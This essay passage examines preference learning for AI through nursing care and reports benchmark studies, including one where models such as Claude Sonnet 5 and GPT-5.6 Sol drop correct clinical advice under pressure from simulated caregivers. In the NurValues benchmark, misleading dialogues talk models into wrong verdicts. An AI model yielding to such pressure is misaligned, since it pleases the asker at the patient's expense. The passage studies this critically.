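Preference learning largely avoids this mistake because the researchers supply the options. A rater reads answers *a* and *b* and picks one. The usual model gives each answer a score *r* and sets

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

When the two scores are equal, the chance of preferring *a* is 50%. It rises to 73% if *a* scores 1 point higher and 88% if *a* scores 2 points higher. A program adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and developers can then train an AI system to write answers that score highly. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. This means the scores don't indicate whether both answers were good or both were poor.

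Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the method then finds the closest fit the model allows, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. Even a perfect fit can hide strong disagreement among raters. Suppose half the raters strongly want a full explanation of the beeping pump and the other half strongly want two short sentences. Their choices split evenly, so the learner gives both answers the same score, just as it would if nobody cared which they got.

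The data also don't show which qualities of an answer made raters prefer it, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Raters might prefer the short answer because it mentions the call button early, but the learner might infer that they preferred it for being short.

### Whose judgement?

A developer also has to decide whose choices count. For the man with the drip, there are at least four candidates:

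| Judge | Can see | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | His breathing, his grip, the drip and the other patients | Fear that he hides |
| Patient | Whether he felt safer | Risks he doesn't know about, and who else needed the nurse |
| Relative | What he was like before he fell ill | What happens at night, and where her own worries differ from his |
| Outside rater | The wording of an answer | Nearly everything that happens on the ward |

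These judges disagree. In the Irish survey of missed care, for example, patients reported missed mouth care considerably more often than nurses did. But Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the AI papers they read did not identify whose values the AI should follow. Papers that gave the number of raters usually had fewer than 100.

Dillard-Wright and Smith, in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, note that the people who produce training data, such as raters, often earn little or nothing, and compare this hidden labour to unpaid care at home. They also ask who defines the problem an AI system is meant to solve. For example, a tool that assigns nurses to shifts might address a shortage of nurses or a shortage of money, which call for different solutions.

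### When the person asking isn't the patient

When a daughter asks an AI system about her father's care, she judges an answer whose consequences fall on him. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested what models do when the person asking prefers an option that is worse for the patient. They used a language model to write 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally among older people, children and animals. Each case has a recommended action and an inferior one.

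A model playing the caregiver then asked for advice in 13 ways. In some conversations the caregiver expressed no preference, in others the caregiver favored the inferior action, and in some the caregiver also showed distress or claimed to know the patient best. The medical facts stayed the same. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and another model judged when the advice first became inappropriate, meaning it put the patient at a real clinical disadvantage.

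The last two columns of the table cover only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | First answer appropriate | Inappropriate by turn five, no preference | Inappropriate by turn five, caregiver wants the inferior action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
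| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the models usually gave the right answer at first but often abandoned it when the caregiver kept asking. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases in its first response and in 42.0% after one follow-up. In one conversation, it still raised clinical objections but offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk.

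In 112 cases about older people, the researchers compared a caregiver's request with the same request from the patient. The patient's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points over a neutral conversation, and the caregiver's raised it by 33.4, a difference well within the margin of error. One might expect an adviser to give more weight to patients' wishes about their own bodies than to caregivers' wishes. When caregivers wanted the inferior action, only 12.6% of the models' first inappropriate answers and 17.5% of their final answers that were still appropriate included a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them.

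The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of 60 conversations and also found more inappropriate advice when the caregiver wanted the inferior action. But their ratings of the matched conversations showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 when a model acted as judge. The caregivers were also simulated and unusually persistent, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real life.

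Some of the failures may have been reasonable compromises. Of the five ways of pressing for the inferior action, stressing practical difficulties worked best on every model and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate to 65.2%. But Mr Zomer's nurse also changed his blood sugar monitoring plan to one he might manage. The judge could accept established alternatives to the recommended action, but it would be hard to tell from a written case whether a daughter was making excuses or describing the only care she could provide.

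Mishra and colleagues don't establish why the models gave way. An obvious possible cause is training on people's preferences, which can reward an answer for pleasing its reader. Telling the models to put the patient first helped somewhat. In the cases about children where caregivers both showed a manner such as distress and wanted the inferior action, this instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

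### A test built from nursing codes

In *NurValues*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models judge nurses' conduct as nurses do. They took five values (altruism, human dignity, integrity, justice and professionalism) from nursing's ethical codes, including those of the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China. They then spent more than 300 hours between December 2024 and April 2025 observing nurses in three hospitals in Zhejiang, China, ranging from a city hospital to a rural clinic. They stopped when they were recording fewer than three new kinds of incident a day.

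This gave them 976 cases. Four nurses independently chose one or two values for each case and decided whether the nurse in it had acted in line with them, and a fifth settled disagreements. The researchers counted the 124 cases with two values twice, which made 1,100. They used OpenAI's model o1 to write an opposite version of each, for example by moving two vaccines from separate arms to the same arm. For a harder test, they had o1 turn all 2,200 cases into dialogues in which one speaker tries to talk the other into the wrong verdict.

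The table gives the accuracy of some of the 23 models, and of two nurses who judged 100 cases at each level.

| Judge | Plain cases | Misleading dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.8% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 94.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.1% | 6.7% |
| Average of all 23 models | 89.8% | 38.8% |
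| Average of two nurses | 91.5% | 91.0% |

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 6.7% means that the misleading speaker nearly always won. These scores date from 2025, but the much newer models that Mishra and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. They often gave the right answer first and then dropped it under pressure.

Justice was the hardest value for the models. On the plain cases, they averaged 83.3 for justice and 91.5 for human dignity, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives both verdicts equal weight. But only 74 of the 2,200 plain cases concerned justice, and o1 had written half of those. Observers may have seen few examples because they would have to watch a nurse with many patients to tell whether she divides her time fairly.

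Judging a written case leaves out much of what a nurse has to do. Each question specifies which value to consider, so the model doesn't have to notice what is at stake. When a case involves two values, the model judges them in separate questions and never has to choose between, say, honesty and kindness. An observer has already picked out the relevant facts from everything happening on the ward. A model that can recognise good conduct in someone else may still not act that way itself.

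### Recording more than preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts work before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure, like the nurse who skipped the conversation. The paper also criticises plain written principles, such as those in AI constitutions, because a word like "helpful" doesn't explain how helpfulness relates to other aims.

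They propose "thick models of value", which put conditions on what counts as a value. A developer could:

- accept only what people consider part of living well, and leave out mere means such as getting rich
- require a link to situations in which people actually relied on the value
- check that it remains useful from different points of view
- require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission

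For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

One existing method is to interview people about a difficult choice and record what they paid attention to. A nurse might say she watched whether the frightened man kept glancing at the pump. That would guide a system better than the word "compassion", and would apply to new patients better than a preference for one answer. NIC's entry for Humor already includes similar guidance for nurses, which is to find out what the patient enjoys and watch how he reacts.

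Nursing also suggests two difficulties. First, if Polanyi is right, nurses rely on clues they aren't aware of, so interviews will miss them. Second, somebody has to decide what counts as a value, just as NANDA's committees decided which problems belonged to nurses. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

Smart and colleagues want AI researchers to draw on anthropology and philosophy as well as economics. They found that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable, but only 3% described them in their social setting. The 3% is very rough, since the annotators agreed on that question only about half the time. They also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest an AI system's values as models replace human raters. The caregiver study relied heavily on models, which wrote its cases, played the caregivers and did most of the judging.

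Rousse (2026) goes further in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, arguing that people create values through care rather than holding them ready-made for a system to extract. Rousse divides care into four skills: noticing what calls for attention, putting a vague concern into words, committing to something without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. If so, a system may try to learn a value before the person has finished forming it. This may have been true of Mol's patient Mr Gevaert, who had to weigh his eyesight against his company. A system could help him think, but predicting his answer from other drivers' choices would cut that thinking short.

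Rousse also says that carers often act against a person's immediate preferences for the person's own good, whereas current AI systems mostly cater to what people want. The caregiver study supports this criticism of AI systems. But a system that overrides people's preferences has to know what is good for them, and Rousse offers no test of whether it does. Caring alone doesn't give it that knowledge, since Rousse notes that drug cartels also care about their work.

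### What language models have already read

A language model starts with far more information than the learner that misjudged the nurse. Its training text includes novels about dying parents, patients' memoirs and conversations between tired nurses, which together contain much more about care than any hospital chart. If asked why a nurse skipped a conversation at the end of her shift, it would probably suggest that she ran out of time. On this view, preference learning only has to draw out what the model has already learned from text.

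The test results support much of this argument. Five of the six models in the caregiver study gave appropriate first answers in at least 88% of cases, and 16 of the 23 models in NurValues agreed with the nurses on more than 90% of the plain cases. Some of that skill may come from later training, but models would be unlikely to do so well if most of what nurses value were missing from text.

Still, general text can teach a model that some frightened people welcome a hand on the arm, but not whether a particular patient would. A nurse can often tell by watching the patient. A model without a camera can't, but its replies could at least include questions about what they want. The models' replies in the caregiver study seldom did.

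Text also over-represents people who can write and have something to tell. A woman with advanced dementia won't write a memoir, and if her daughter writes one, it will describe what mattered to the daughter. Few people write about a nurse who moved the call button closer. Some concerns exist before anyone has words for them. Rousse gives the example of "sexual harassment", a phrase that helped women recognise and organise against mistreatment they already experienced. A model trained only on earlier text would have learned much less about that mistreatment.

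Even where written sources cover a subject well, they conflict. One memoir praises a blunt nurse and another condemns one, and reading both doesn't settle how blunt to be with a particular patient. Later training has to favour some responses over others, so developers must still decide whose judgement to use.

Training on more text may also do little to stop models from yielding to pressure. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the nurses on 94.6% of plain cases, so it usually had the knowledge it needed, but agreement fell to 43.0% when a speaker argued for the wrong verdict. A nurse who let a patient's daughter talk her out of the right treatment might see him get worse the next day, and her colleagues would probably criticize the decision. A model's conversation with the daughter may end before anyone knows what happened to him.
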